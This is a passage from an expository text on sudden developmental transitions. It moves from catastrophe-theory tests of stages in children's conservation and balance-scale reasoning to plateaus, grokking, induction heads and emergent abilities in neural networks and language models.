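A network can go through the rules in order without ever changing suddenly. Brainerd had argued that nobody could test for sudden change in children, because an observer cannot distinguish a true jump from a smooth but rapid acceleration. In 1992 the Dutch psychologists Han van der Maas and Peter Molenaar answered him in *Psychological Review*, using catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how gradual causes can have sudden effects. *Modeling developmental transitions in adaptive resonance theory* (Raijmakers and Molenaar, 2004) explains that this gave psychologists a set of predictions they could check. The model and the predictions also appear in a later chapter by van der Maas and Molenaar, *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development* (1995).

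In the cusp model, a behaviour *x*, such as a test score, depends on two quantities, *a* and *b*, that change gradually. Imagine a ball on a landscape whose height at *x* is

*V* = *x*⁴/4 − *bx*²/2 − *ax*.

The ball can rest only where the ground is level, which means that the slope is zero:

*x*³ − *bx* − *a* = 0.

If *b* is zero or negative, there is one such point for every value of *a*, and *x* changes smoothly as *a* changes. If *b* is positive, there can be two valleys with a hill between them. Raising *a* tilts the landscape towards the upper valley, but a ball in the lower valley stays there until that valley disappears, then rolls all the way to the upper one.

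A valley disappears when it merges with the hilltop. At that point the curvature of the ground, 3*x*² − *b*, is zero as well, so *x*² = *b*/3. The equation for level ground can be rewritten as *a* = *x*(*x*² − *b*), which now becomes *a* = −2*bx*/3. Squaring both sides and replacing *x*² with *b*/3 gives the condition for a jump:

27*a*² = 4*b*³.

With *b* = 3, the condition is 27*a*² = 108, so *a* is 2 or −2. If *a* slowly rises from −3, *x* creeps up from −2.10 to −1 and then jumps to 2 as *a* passes 2. If *a* then falls, *x* stays high until *a* reaches −2, where it drops from 1 to −2. Between the two jump points, the value of *x* depends on where it was before:

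| *a* (with *b* = 3) | *x* while *a* is rising | *x* while *a* is falling |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2.10 | −2.10 |
| −1 | −1.88 | 1.53 |
| 0 | −1.73 | 1.73 |
| 1 | −1.53 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 2.10 |

Van der Maas and Molenaar applied the model to the conservation of liquid. The misleading height of the liquid pulls a child towards the wrong answer, and the child's cognitive capacity pulls towards the right one. If both influences are weak, the child guesses. If both are strong, there are two stable states, so two very similar children can give opposite answers. Van der Maas and Molenaar called the model preliminary because they were unsure how to define the cognitive influence, though most of their tests did not depend on that definition.

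The tests look for the eight catastrophe flags, which Robert Gilmore had derived in 1981.

| Flag | What an observer would see | Can appear before the jump? |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | A very small change in conditions produces a large change in behaviour | No |
| Bimodality | Scores cluster around two values | No |
| Inaccessibility | Scores between the two clusters are missing, because the state between them is unstable | No |
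| Hysteresis | The jump up and the jump down happen under different conditions | No |
| Divergence | Learners who start almost alike end up in different states | No |
| Anomalous variance | Behaviour fluctuates much more, and unusual strategies appear | Yes |
| Divergence of linear response | A small disturbance causes a large swing | Yes |
| Critical slowing down | Behaviour takes longer to return to normal after a disturbance | Yes |

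Van der Maas and Molenaar write that three flags may predict a transition. Mathematically, these are the last three, which all depend on the curvature of the valley. This curvature falls to zero at the jump. As a valley flattens, a small push moves the ball further, the ball takes longer to roll back, and random pushes spread its position more widely. Each effect grows roughly in proportion to one divided by the curvature. With *b* = 3, the curvature of the lower valley is 6 at *a* = 0 but only about 1.2 at *a* = 1.9, so the effects are about five times as large shortly before the jump. Scientists have looked for such signs of approaching shifts in ecosystems, as Kefi et al. (2013) describe, and in the climate, as Clarke et al. (2026) do.

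Some flags are more convincing than others. A smooth acceleration can look like a sudden jump and leave few learners with intermediate scores, so two clusters of scores are weak evidence of a discontinuity. Researchers later also found such clusters among language models trained from different random starting points. Van der Maas and Molenaar regarded hysteresis and divergence as much stronger evidence because the rival models did not predict them.

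### What the flags showed in children

To look for jumps in conservation, van der Maas and Molenaar put computers in four classrooms and had 101 children, aged about six to ten, take a conservation test eleven times over seven months. Thirty-one used both conserving and non-conserving strategies during the study. Twenty-four of these improved sharply between consecutive sessions, about three weeks apart. A model with a single step fitted their scores better than a curve flexible enough to bend six times. But van der Maas and Molenaar acknowledged that a rapid, smooth improvement could also happen within three weeks. Their best case was one child who changed during a pause of about thirty seconds within a session.

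Some children who were about to change also answered "equal" to every problem, even when the amounts differed. They may have discovered that pouring leaves equal amounts equal and applied the idea too widely. Van der Maas and Molenaar counted this as possible evidence of anomalous variance. They also looked for hysteresis by rolling clay into longer and longer sausages and then shortening them again, but the results were inconclusive.

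In the largest test, Jansen and van der Maas (2001), in *Evidence for the Phase transition from Rule I to Rule II*, used the balance scale to test 314 children aged 6 to 10 in one experiment and 302 in another. They looked for five of the flags and found bimodality, inaccessibility, hysteresis and the sudden jump, but not divergence. They considered this strong evidence for a discontinuous change from Rule I to Rule II.

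Schapiro and McClelland (2009), in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition in the balance scale task*, break down the results of the first experiment. On the opening test, a child using Rule I should have scored one and a child using Rule II should have scored four. About 52% of the children scored one and 24% scored four, while only 13% scored in between, at two or three.

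To test for hysteresis, Jansen and van der Maas used nine pictures with equal numbers of weights on both sides. The difference between the two distances grew from picture to picture and then shrank. A child on the verge of Rule II might ignore a small difference but notice a large one. If the child kept using distance even after the difference had shrunk to its original size, the researchers counted a sudden jump. If the child went back to ignoring distance, but at a smaller difference than the one that had made the child start using it, they counted hysteresis. If the child switched both ways at the same difference, they counted neither, since anyone who can notice only large differences would do that.

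Only seven of the 314 children showed hysteresis, and only 26 showed a sudden jump. In a control series, where only the shade of the weights changed, no child showed hysteresis but nine still showed a sudden jump, so some of the 26 might have changed their answers anyway. Supporters of the cusp model treated hysteresis as sufficient proof of discontinuity, but three of the seven children who showed it switched back only one step later than they had switched up.

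### Did the networks jump?

Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996), in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, had already replicated McClelland's network and applied catastrophe theory to it. They found no evidence of stage transitions. A further experiment suggested that such networks learn links between stimuli and responses but don't acquire the kind of rule that Piagetian theories describe. Raijmakers and colleagues concluded that networks of this type could not reproduce the discontinuities found in children.

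Schapiro and McClelland ran the same network on Jansen and van der Maas's problems. They trained ten copies, tested each one repeatedly during training, and treated every test session as a different child. The scores formed two clusters, as the children's had, but there were no sudden jumps and no hysteresis. Neither could have occurred, because they had fixed the connections during each test, so the network always gave the same answer to the same picture, regardless of which pictures came just before.

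They then added random variation to the activity of the units and let the network's attention to weight and distance change during the test. The attention setting for each dimension multiplied the signals to that dimension's hidden units. After each answer, the program adjusted both settings to make that answer more definite, without using the correct answer. For example, if the outputs were 0.83 for left and 0.21 for right, the answer counted as "left", and the program changed the settings to bring the outputs closer to 1 and 0. A large difference in distance could therefore increase the network's attention to distance, and the increase could carry over to the next, smaller difference.

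With these changes, the network showed the same four flags as the children and, like them, no divergence:

| Pattern in the hysteresis test | Children | Original network | Extended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | 8.3% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Hysteresis | 2.2% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Switch both ways at the same difference | 3.5% | 16.3% | 5.5% |

Schapiro and McClelland argued that a gradual process can produce all four flags, and they did not conclude that their network had stages. When the network improved between the opening and closing tests, its score usually rose from one to two or three, and rarely straight to four. Its sudden jumps happened when the difference in distance was small, as expected if it had already been somewhat sensitive to distance and became slightly more so. They argued that the change in most children is probably gradual too.

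This argument weakens the case for stages in children, but it doesn't explain every child's results. Among children who began with a score of one and improved, 57% ended with two or three, compared with 89% of the network's test sessions. The rest skipped those middle scores. Eleven of the 26 children who showed a sudden jump did so only when the difference in distance reached four or five pegs. The extended network never jumped at a difference of four, and Schapiro and McClelland did not test it at five. They accepted that some children might change abruptly or use explicit rules.

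Part of the disagreement is about what the flags are supposed to detect. Catastrophe theory assumes that the underlying causes change gradually, so small adjustments inside a network don't rule out a discontinuity in its behaviour. The test is whether two stable states exist under the same conditions, with an unstable state between them. A few flags in test scores are indirect evidence of these states, but in a network researchers can look for the states directly.

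Raijmakers and Molenaar reported such an analysis in 2004 for a different kind of network, which sorts patterns into categories. As they gradually changed how far the connections between units reached, stable states appeared and disappeared at definite points, as in the cusp model. The network could switch from representing a category with one active unit to representing it with several. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had argued that a learner can become more powerful only by gaining new resources, as Shultz and colleagues' network does when it adds a unit. Raijmakers and Molenaar presented their result as a counterexample because their network kept the same number of units. The result shows that a true discontinuity is possible in an artificial network, but the network learned only a handful of simple patterns, and they did not test it on the balance scale.

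### Fitting networks to known stages

All the balance scale networks were built after Siegler described the four rules, and their designers used the children's results to choose the set-up. Both McClelland and Shultz's team trained their networks on lists that favoured weight. Shultz's team chose their method after trial runs in which other methods produced the wrong sequence or hardly any learning. Schapiro and McClelland chose which part of training to analyse so that the network's range of scores would roughly match the children's. They also tried other amounts of random variation and another way for the network to change during the test, and kept the version that fitted best.

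This is a reasonable way to look for an explanation, and it shows that small, gradual changes can produce behaviour that looks like a sequence of rules. But the explanation came after the behaviour had been observed, so it fails the first of the five conditions for a prediction. To make a real forecast, researchers could have measured how often children encounter differences in weight and in distance, trained a network on those proportions, and published the sequence of rules it appeared to follow before testing any children. Shultz and colleagues suggested taking such measurements, but neither they nor McClelland had any.

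They found one effect in their networks before they knew it existed in children. The networks did better on problems where the torques on the two sides differed more, as Ferretti and Butterfield had reported of children in 1986. This match is more impressive than the sequence of rules because nobody had designed the networks to produce it. But the inference goes from networks to children, and the effect counts against strict stages, because a child who truly ignored distance would ignore a large difference in distance as completely as a small one.

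Shultz and colleagues also predicted that children too young for Rule I might give more correct answers overall than children who use it, because their networks' error rose as Rule I emerged. But higher error doesn't necessarily mean fewer correct answers. They measured error by squaring the distance between each output and its target, which counts a definite wrong answer as a larger error than an undecided one. On equal numbers of the six problem types, a child who follows Rule I gets half right, compared with about a third for a child who guesses at random.

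## 2013 to 2023: why networks can learn suddenly

The balance scale networks sometimes improved in bursts, but their designers had to run each network to find out when. In 2013, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli at Stanford studied a network simple enough to solve with calculus. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, they showed that many small, steady adjustments can produce a long plateau followed by rapid improvement.

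### One equation for the wait and the jump

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) studied a deep linear network. It has a hidden layer, and each unit only adds up the signals it receives, multiplied by the weights of its connections. In their example, a network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The animals can move and the plants cannot, and each item also has a property of its own, such as flying or having bark.

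A standard technique called singular value decomposition breaks these facts into patterns, each linking a group of items to a group of properties. One pattern separates animals from plants, another the bird from the fish, and another the tree from the flower. Each pattern has a strength, *s*, which is larger if the pattern accounts for more of the data.

A signal has to cross two sets of weights to get from an item to its properties. Call the weights that carry one pattern *p* and *q*. The network's own version of the pattern then has the strength *a* = *pq*, and training raises *a* from near zero towards *s*. Each weight changes in proportion to the other weight and to the remaining error:

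τ d*p*/d*t* = *q*(*s* − *a*) and τ d*q*/d*t* = *p*(*s* − *a*).

Here τ is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate, the size of each adjustment. If *p* and *q* start out equal, the two equations combine into one:

τ d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*).

When *a* is tiny, the right-hand side is tiny too, so the network hardly improves. Growth is fastest at *a* = *s*/2 and slows down again as *a* approaches *s*. From a starting value *a*₀, the pattern reaches half its final strength at

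*t* = (τ/2*s*) ln((*s* − *a*₀)/*a*₀).

If *a*₀ is 0.001, this happens at about 1.04τ for a pattern with *s* = 4 and at about 3.45τ for a pattern with *s* = 1.

| Time | Strong pattern (*s* = 4) | Weak pattern (*s* = 1) | Growth of weak pattern since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | |
| 1τ | 1.71 | 0.007 | 7.3 times |
| 2τ | 4.00 | 0.052 | 7.1 times |
| 3τ | 4.00 | 0.288 | 5.6 times |
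| 4τ | 4.00 | 0.749 | 2.6 times |
| 5τ | 4.00 | 0.957 | 1.3 times |

On an ordinary chart, the weak pattern looks flat until about 2τ and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic scale, it climbs in an almost straight line from the start, because it grows about sevenfold in each of the first two units of time. Smaller starting weights delay the rise but don't make it longer. If *a*₀ is one millionth, the weak pattern takes about 6.9τ to reach half strength, twice as long as before, but still takes only about 2.2τ to go from 10% to 90% of its final strength.

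Both the wait and the order come from having two layers of weights. A network without a hidden layer can compute the same functions, but each of its weights changes in proportion to the error alone. It therefore learns all the patterns together, quickly at first and then more and more slowly, and every pattern reaches half strength at about 0.69τ, whatever its *s*.

A steep rise of this kind is not a discontinuity in van der Maas and Molenaar's sense, because their cusp model requires two stable states under the same conditions and this equation has only one, at *a* = *s*. Even a tiny positive value of *a* grows toward *s*. The rise looks like a jump because it is much shorter than the wait before it.

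### From animals to birds and fish

The theory was partly about how children learn. Psychologists had long reported that children distinguish broad categories, such as animals and plants, before finer ones, such as birds and fish. They had also reported that children's knowledge can change little for a long time and then reorganise abruptly. In their 2018 paper, Saxe and colleagues derived the broad-to-fine order mathematically. When categories are nested, the broad distinctions account for more of the data, so they have a larger *s* and the network learns them first.

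Between two transitions, the network also makes a kind of mistake seen in children. Some children believe that worms have bones, a belief they can't have learned from experience. Once the network has separated animals from plants but not yet birds from fish, it treats the canary and the salmon alike. Its estimate of whether a salmon can fly rises towards one half, the average for the two animals, then falls back to zero when the network learns to tell them apart. The network without a hidden layer never makes such mistakes.

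But the order depends on the data. Saxe and colleagues showed that if intermediate categories, such as birds and fish, differ enough from each other, they have a larger *s* than the broad ones and the network learns them faster. Similarly, the balance scale networks followed the children's sequence only when their training favoured weight.

Most practical networks are nonlinear, meaning that their units do more than add. In the 2013 paper, a small nonlinear network followed the linear theory's curves fairly well, though Saxe and colleagues thought this probably depended on the problem. Later theorists describe each plateau as time spent near a saddle, a point where the error is level but can still fall in some direction, like the ground at the top of a mountain pass. In *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026), a network stays near each saddle while the next pattern grows from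 a tiny size, then moves quickly to the next saddle. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) summarises earlier results on how depth affects the first plateau in linear networks. As the starting weights get smaller, this plateau lengthens only logarithmically in networks with two layers of weights, but as a power in deeper networks, where it can be far longer.

The loss of a large language model usually falls smoothly, but Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that this average hides bursts of learning. They split the loss into curves for groups of similar examples, in arithmetic and in English text, and found sudden improvements that did not show in the overall curve. Siegler had run into a related problem when average solution times hid the variety of methods that children used.

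### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported a much longer wait. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on division modulo 97. Modular arithmetic wraps around like a clock, so on a clock with 97 hours, 90 + 10 makes 3. Division reverses multiplication on the same clock. The network received every number as an arbitrary symbol, so its input didn't show that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained it on half of the 9,312 possible problems and tested it on the rest.

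The network answered almost all of the training problems correctly in fewer than 1,000 steps. On the unseen problems, it showed little sign of learning until about step 100,000, and its accuracy approached 100% only around step one million. Power and colleagues called this late success grokking. The loss on unseen problems rose until about step 100,000 before falling, and engineers would normally stop training when they saw such a rise.

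The wait depended strongly on the amount of data. On another task, combining different ways of reordering five objects, the network could learn from 25–30% of the problems, but each percentage point removed in that range lengthened the median time to learn by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five points would make it five to eight times as long. With plenty of data, accuracy on the training and unseen problems rose at closer to the same time.

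### What changed during the wait

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took a trained network apart to find out what had been going on. Their transformer learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It had come to represent numbers as positions on a circle, and it added two numbers *x* and *y* as follows:

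1. For each of five frequencies *k*, it turned every number *n* into the angle 2π*kn*/113, much as a clock hand turns an hour into an angle.
2. It combined the angles for *x* and *y*, using the rules of trigonometry for the sine and cosine of a sum.
3. For each possible answer *c*, it computed the cosine of 2π*k*(*x* + *y* − *c*)/113, which is 1 if *c* is correct.
4. It added the results for the five frequencies and gave the answer with the highest total.

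One frequency would not be enough to single out the correct answer. With *k* = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer's 1. With *k* = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The other three frequencies were 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and this wrong one about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing nearly everything except those five lowered it by 70%.

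They could then look for the same mechanism in earlier checkpoints. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change steadily before an ability appears in test scores. Restricted loss is the loss when the output keeps only the five frequencies, so it falls as the circular method develops. Excluded loss is the loss on the training problems with those frequencies removed from the output, so it rises as the network relies less on memorised answers. An epoch is one pass through all the training problems.

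| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Low and flat | High and flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network built its general method during the 8,000 epochs when its test score hardly changed. The score jumped during the cleanup, when the network lost its memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Memorising thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than using the circular method, so weight decay favours the circular method once it works.

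Nobody could have used these measures to predict that first jump, because Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to know which frequencies to measure. The same is usually true of progress measures, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI. A measure designed for one network also may not suit another that solves the same task differently. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes earlier work that found two different algorithms for modular addition in trained transformers, nicknamed Clock and Pizza. More general measures exist, such as the local learning coefficient, an estimate of a network's effective complexity.

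### How general is grokking?

Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some other pressure towards simpler solutions. Yet the most dramatic run that Power and colleagues reported had no weight decay. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) use a model they could solve to explain how this is possible. One weak feature in their data always indicates the right answer, and hundreds of random features match the training answers only by accident. The model quickly gets the training examples right by fitting the random features. Meanwhile, its use of the informative feature grows slowly, following approximately the same S-shaped curve as a pattern in Saxe and colleagues' network. Weight decay is not necessary, and too much of it keeps the model's use of the informative feature so weak that accuracy on new examples never reaches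 the target.

Experiments on addition modulo 97 show the same upper limit. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), ten networks trained at each level of weight decay:

| Weight decay | Networks that grokked | Average steps until grokking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | |

Other pressures on the weights can also lead to sudden learning. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) includes networks that learned to generalise while their weights grew in overall size, by the usual measure. So shrinking weights can't be the whole explanation. Shrinkage is also a poor early warning because, according to *ILDR* (2026), it usually comes at or after the jump.

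Grokking also occurs outside neural networks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, produced it in linear regression, a basic statistical technique. But it may be rare in practice. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it in models trained on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in models trained on arithmetic. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) concluded that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic conditions had failed.

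Language models show a partly similar pattern. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tested small models on five points of English grammar, comparing examples whose key phrase appeared word for word in the training text with examples whose key phrase did not. The models mastered the familiar phrases before the unfamiliar ones. The training text may still have contained other sentences that used the same rules, so this separation is weaker than the one between seen and unseen sums.

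### Hidden progress on a needle-in-a-haystack problem

A network may also go a long time without improving when it has nothing to memorise. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied a task equivalent to tossing 50 coins and having the network predict whether the number of heads among three particular coins is odd or even, without being told which three. There are 19,600 possible sets of three, and finding only some of the right coins doesn't help. A guess based on two right coins and one wrong one is correct exactly half the time, the same as a guess based on three wrong coins.

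The networks' error typically stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped quickly to zero. Two results suggest that the networks were not just searching at random until they got lucky. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of a million runs of one set-up did. Runs that began with the same weights also took similar times to learn, even when they trained on different examples.

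Barak and colleagues found that the first adjustments change the weights for the relevant coins slightly differently from the rest, and further training amplifies the difference. They tracked this hidden progress by measuring how far the weights had moved from their starting values. For an idealised network, they proved that the error is at least 49% for almost all of the training time, and that this share of the time approaches 100% as the number of coins grows.

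Two of the network designs the researchers tested had no plateau. These designs used a different formula for the output of the hidden units, and their error fell steadily from the start. Commons's model of hierarchical complexity assigns an order of difficulty based only on the task. Here the task was the same, but whether the network improved suddenly depended on its design.

### Induction heads

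Language models go through a sudden change early in training. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic linked this change to a mechanism called the induction head. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that continues sequences that have occurred before. If "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier in a passage and "Mrs" appears again, the induction head makes "Dursley" more likely as the next word.

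This takes two attention heads in different layers. The first adds to each token a record of the token before it. The second finds an earlier token whose record matches the current token. If the current token is "Mrs", it finds "Dursley", which has the record "Mrs", and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next.

To measure how well models use earlier text to predict later text, Olsson and colleagues compared the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. Early in training, the later token's loss was lower by less than 0.15. Since loss is −ln *p*, the typical probability of the correct token was at most 16% higher at the later position. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the gap in loss widened to about 0.4, equivalent to a 49% higher probability, and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period. In large models, this change came only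 1–2% of the way through training, but it was visible as a bump in the overall loss curve.

The change made some predictions worse. In the opening paragraph of the first *Harry Potter* book, models became better at predicting repeated names but worse at predicting "Potter" the first time "Mrs Potter" appeared, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. Children moving from Rule II to Rule III on the balance scale should also do worse on some problems.

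Three tests suggest that induction heads cause the improvement:

- Models with a single layer, which cannot link two heads in this way, never went through the change.
- Olsson and colleagues altered the design so that one head could use the current token and the one before it together. Single-layer models then did go through the change, and deeper models went through it earlier.
- When they removed the induction heads from small models that consisted only of attention layers, almost all of the advantage from earlier text disappeared.

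They made no such removals in their largest models, so the evidence there is mainly that the two changes happen together. Later work has narrowed the claim. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) studied how models learn a new task from a few examples in their input. Function vector heads, which represent the task the examples share, contributed more to this than induction heads. In larger models, removing induction heads made little more difference than removing heads at random.

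### Grammar in BERT

Google's language model BERT learns by filling in hidden words. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained BERT three times from different random starting weights. Each time, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. During this drop, some attention heads first began to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object, and then the model soon improved sharply at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Both changes were also sudden on continuous measures, so the suddenness did not come from scoring each answer as right or wrong.

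Chen and colleagues tested whether the second change required the first by adding a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised attention to grammatically related words. They compared the models after 100,000 steps. Guessing would give 50% on the grammar test.

| Attention to related words | Loss | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| No interference | 1.77 | 74% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
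| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

When Chen and colleagues suppressed the grammatical attention throughout training, neither change clearly occurred. The models still scored well above chance, so they had found another way to handle some of the grammar. Encouraging the attention did not help, which counts against the idea that reaching an earlier stage sooner speeds up the next. Brief suppression helped slightly, although the benefit faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues think it gave a competing strategy time to develop, which became useful at around 6,000 steps. If suppression continued past that point, the grammatical attention never rose suddenly, even after the suppression ended.

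### Which parts resemble stages

Two of Piaget's four claims have some support here. The evidence is clearest for precondition, because an induction head cannot work without information about the previous token, and BERT's grammar suffered when Chen and colleagues blocked the attention to related words that normally developed first. Brainerd's objection to measurement sequences applies to the induction head, which contains the earlier step as one of its parts. It applies less to BERT, because no definition requires a model to attend to related words before it can judge sentences. The sequence may also be longer, since many function vector heads were induction heads earlier in training.

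There is also some evidence that networks learn things in a particular order. The deep linear network learns stronger patterns first, and *Position* (2025) describes a nonlinear network that learned common skills before rare ones. But the steps vary between models. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared language models with about a billion weights each. Pythia-1B went from near chance to above 90% on subject–verb agreement between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, apparently learning simpler cases before harder ones. OLMo-1B improved in more separate steps, at about 2, 4 and 33 billion tokens.

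Unity, the claim that many tasks improve together, has no such support. Most sudden changes in networks involve one skill. A network that groks addition modulo 113, for example, has learned only that task. Induction heads are the most general case, since they can copy any repeated sequence, but even they perform a single operation. The changes also don't necessarily make a network think more like a human. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) treats induction heads and grammatical attention as parts of one early transition, and reports that models become less humanlike after it.

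### Forecasts from training settings

In 2023 Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had no general way to predict when a jump would happen. Researchers have since made progress with small networks. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derived a formula in which, when weight decay is weak, the delay before grokking is proportional to

(1 − β)/(ηλ),

where η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay and β is the momentum, the share of each adjustment that carries over into the next. Doubling the weight decay should therefore halve the delay. Delays that Kim measured in modular addition followed the formula. In the experiment with ten networks at each level, raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 made grokking about six times as fast, which is less than the factor of ten that simple proportionality would give.

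For induction heads, there is a formula that works on language models of very different sizes. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of training steps before the heads form is approximately

*U* = e^13.26 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62),

where *B* is the number of passages the model reads per step and *C* is the length of each passage in tokens. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens of text. With 512 passages of the same length, it gives about 780 steps, or 407 million tokens. Across models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, the correlation between predicted and observed token counts was 0.986, and knowing a model's size did not improve the prediction. The heads did not form at all when passages had 16 tokens or fewer.

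The formula describes ordinary text and may not hold elsewhere. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that in a simplified task, the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the passage length, whereas Aoyama and colleagues found that longer passages reduce the number of steps. Longer stretches of ordinary text contain more repeated phrases to learn from, which probably explains part of the difference. The formula also gives the same answer for every run with the same settings, as *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) notes, so it cannot explain why one run changes earlier than another.

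Nobody used child psychology to forecast any of these transitions. Saxe and colleagues came closest, but their theory explained the order of learning after it was already known. Psychologists knew that children learn broad categories first, and earlier simulations had shown networks doing the same. Piaget's stages don't include copying repeated text or adding modulo 113. The formulas that do predict timing depend on batch size, passage length and weight decay, which have no obvious equivalents in his account of childhood.

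## 2020 to 2026: do abilities jump as models grow?

The formula for induction heads is about timing within one training run, but a company planning a larger model also wants to know what abilities the extra size will add. This question became pressing in May 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, yet it could do some arithmetic, translate and unscramble anagrams after seeing a few examples in its input.

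### What people expected in 2020 and 2021

The writer Gwern made the enthusiasts' case in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay that has since been expanded. GPT-3's loss had fallen along the same curve as that of smaller models. Gwern expected loss to keep falling as models grew, and new abilities to come with it. Gwern guessed from the graphs that models with about 10 trillion weights would master many existing tests, such as WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to. Gwern named a test and a size, but was extending a trend, not predicting a jump. Gwern had only a question about abilities that had not yet appeared: "How do we predict what emerges when?"

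The blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, agreed that loss would keep falling as developers added data and computation, and that a model that predicted every kind of text perfectly would need most human abilities. But nost doubted that each affordable increase in size would make models noticeably more intelligent, and suggested that most of what people mean by intelligence might depend on a final small reduction in loss that no one could afford to reach.

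In nost's view, greater size mostly "de-noised" abilities that small models already had. A language model is trained to predict how a text continues, mistakes included, so it may fail a test because it has not inferred that the answer should be correct. A larger model that scores better may have improved at the task, or only at inferring what the tester wants. Nost preferred to test models as psychologists test mice, by putting food at the end of the maze. For a language model, this can mean fine-tuning, which is brief extra training on examples of the task. After fine-tuning, a version of BERT 500 times smaller than GPT-3 did about as well as GPT-3 on most of the tasks OpenAI had reported.

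Nost also predicted that larger models would remain weak at abstract reasoning. They became strong at it, but developers had by then also changed their training methods, so the improvement can't be attributed to size alone. Nost had already withdrawn some of the claims when the post appeared.

### Smooth loss, sudden abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that a developer could predict a large model's loss from its size, data and computation, but not its score on a particular task. For example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The model with 13 billion weights got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%.

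Ganguli and colleagues compared the difficulty of predicting a model's specific abilities, rather than its average loss, to the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a season. The average loss covers so many kinds of text that a large change in one of them barely affects it. Suppose the answers to arithmetic problems make up one token in 100,000, and a model goes from giving the right token a probability of 0.01 to giving it 0.99. The loss on those tokens falls from 4.6 to 0.01, but the average loss falls by only about 0.00005.

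Some of the jumps also appeared between models of very different sizes. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects, versions of DeepMind's model Gopher with fewer than 6 billion weights scored under 30%, compared with 25% for guessing. The version with 280 billion weights scored 60%. Without models of intermediate size, nobody could tell whether the score had risen suddenly or gradually.

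The term "emergent abilities" spread through the work of Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, who applied it to abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have. They collected dozens of cases, including these:

| Ability | Model | Weights when it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after fine-tuning to write out the steps | LaMDA (Google) | 40 million |
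| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Mathematical word problems, with written reasoning | LaMDA | 68 billion |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Questions that test truthfulness | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Telling whether a word means the same in two sentences | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion |

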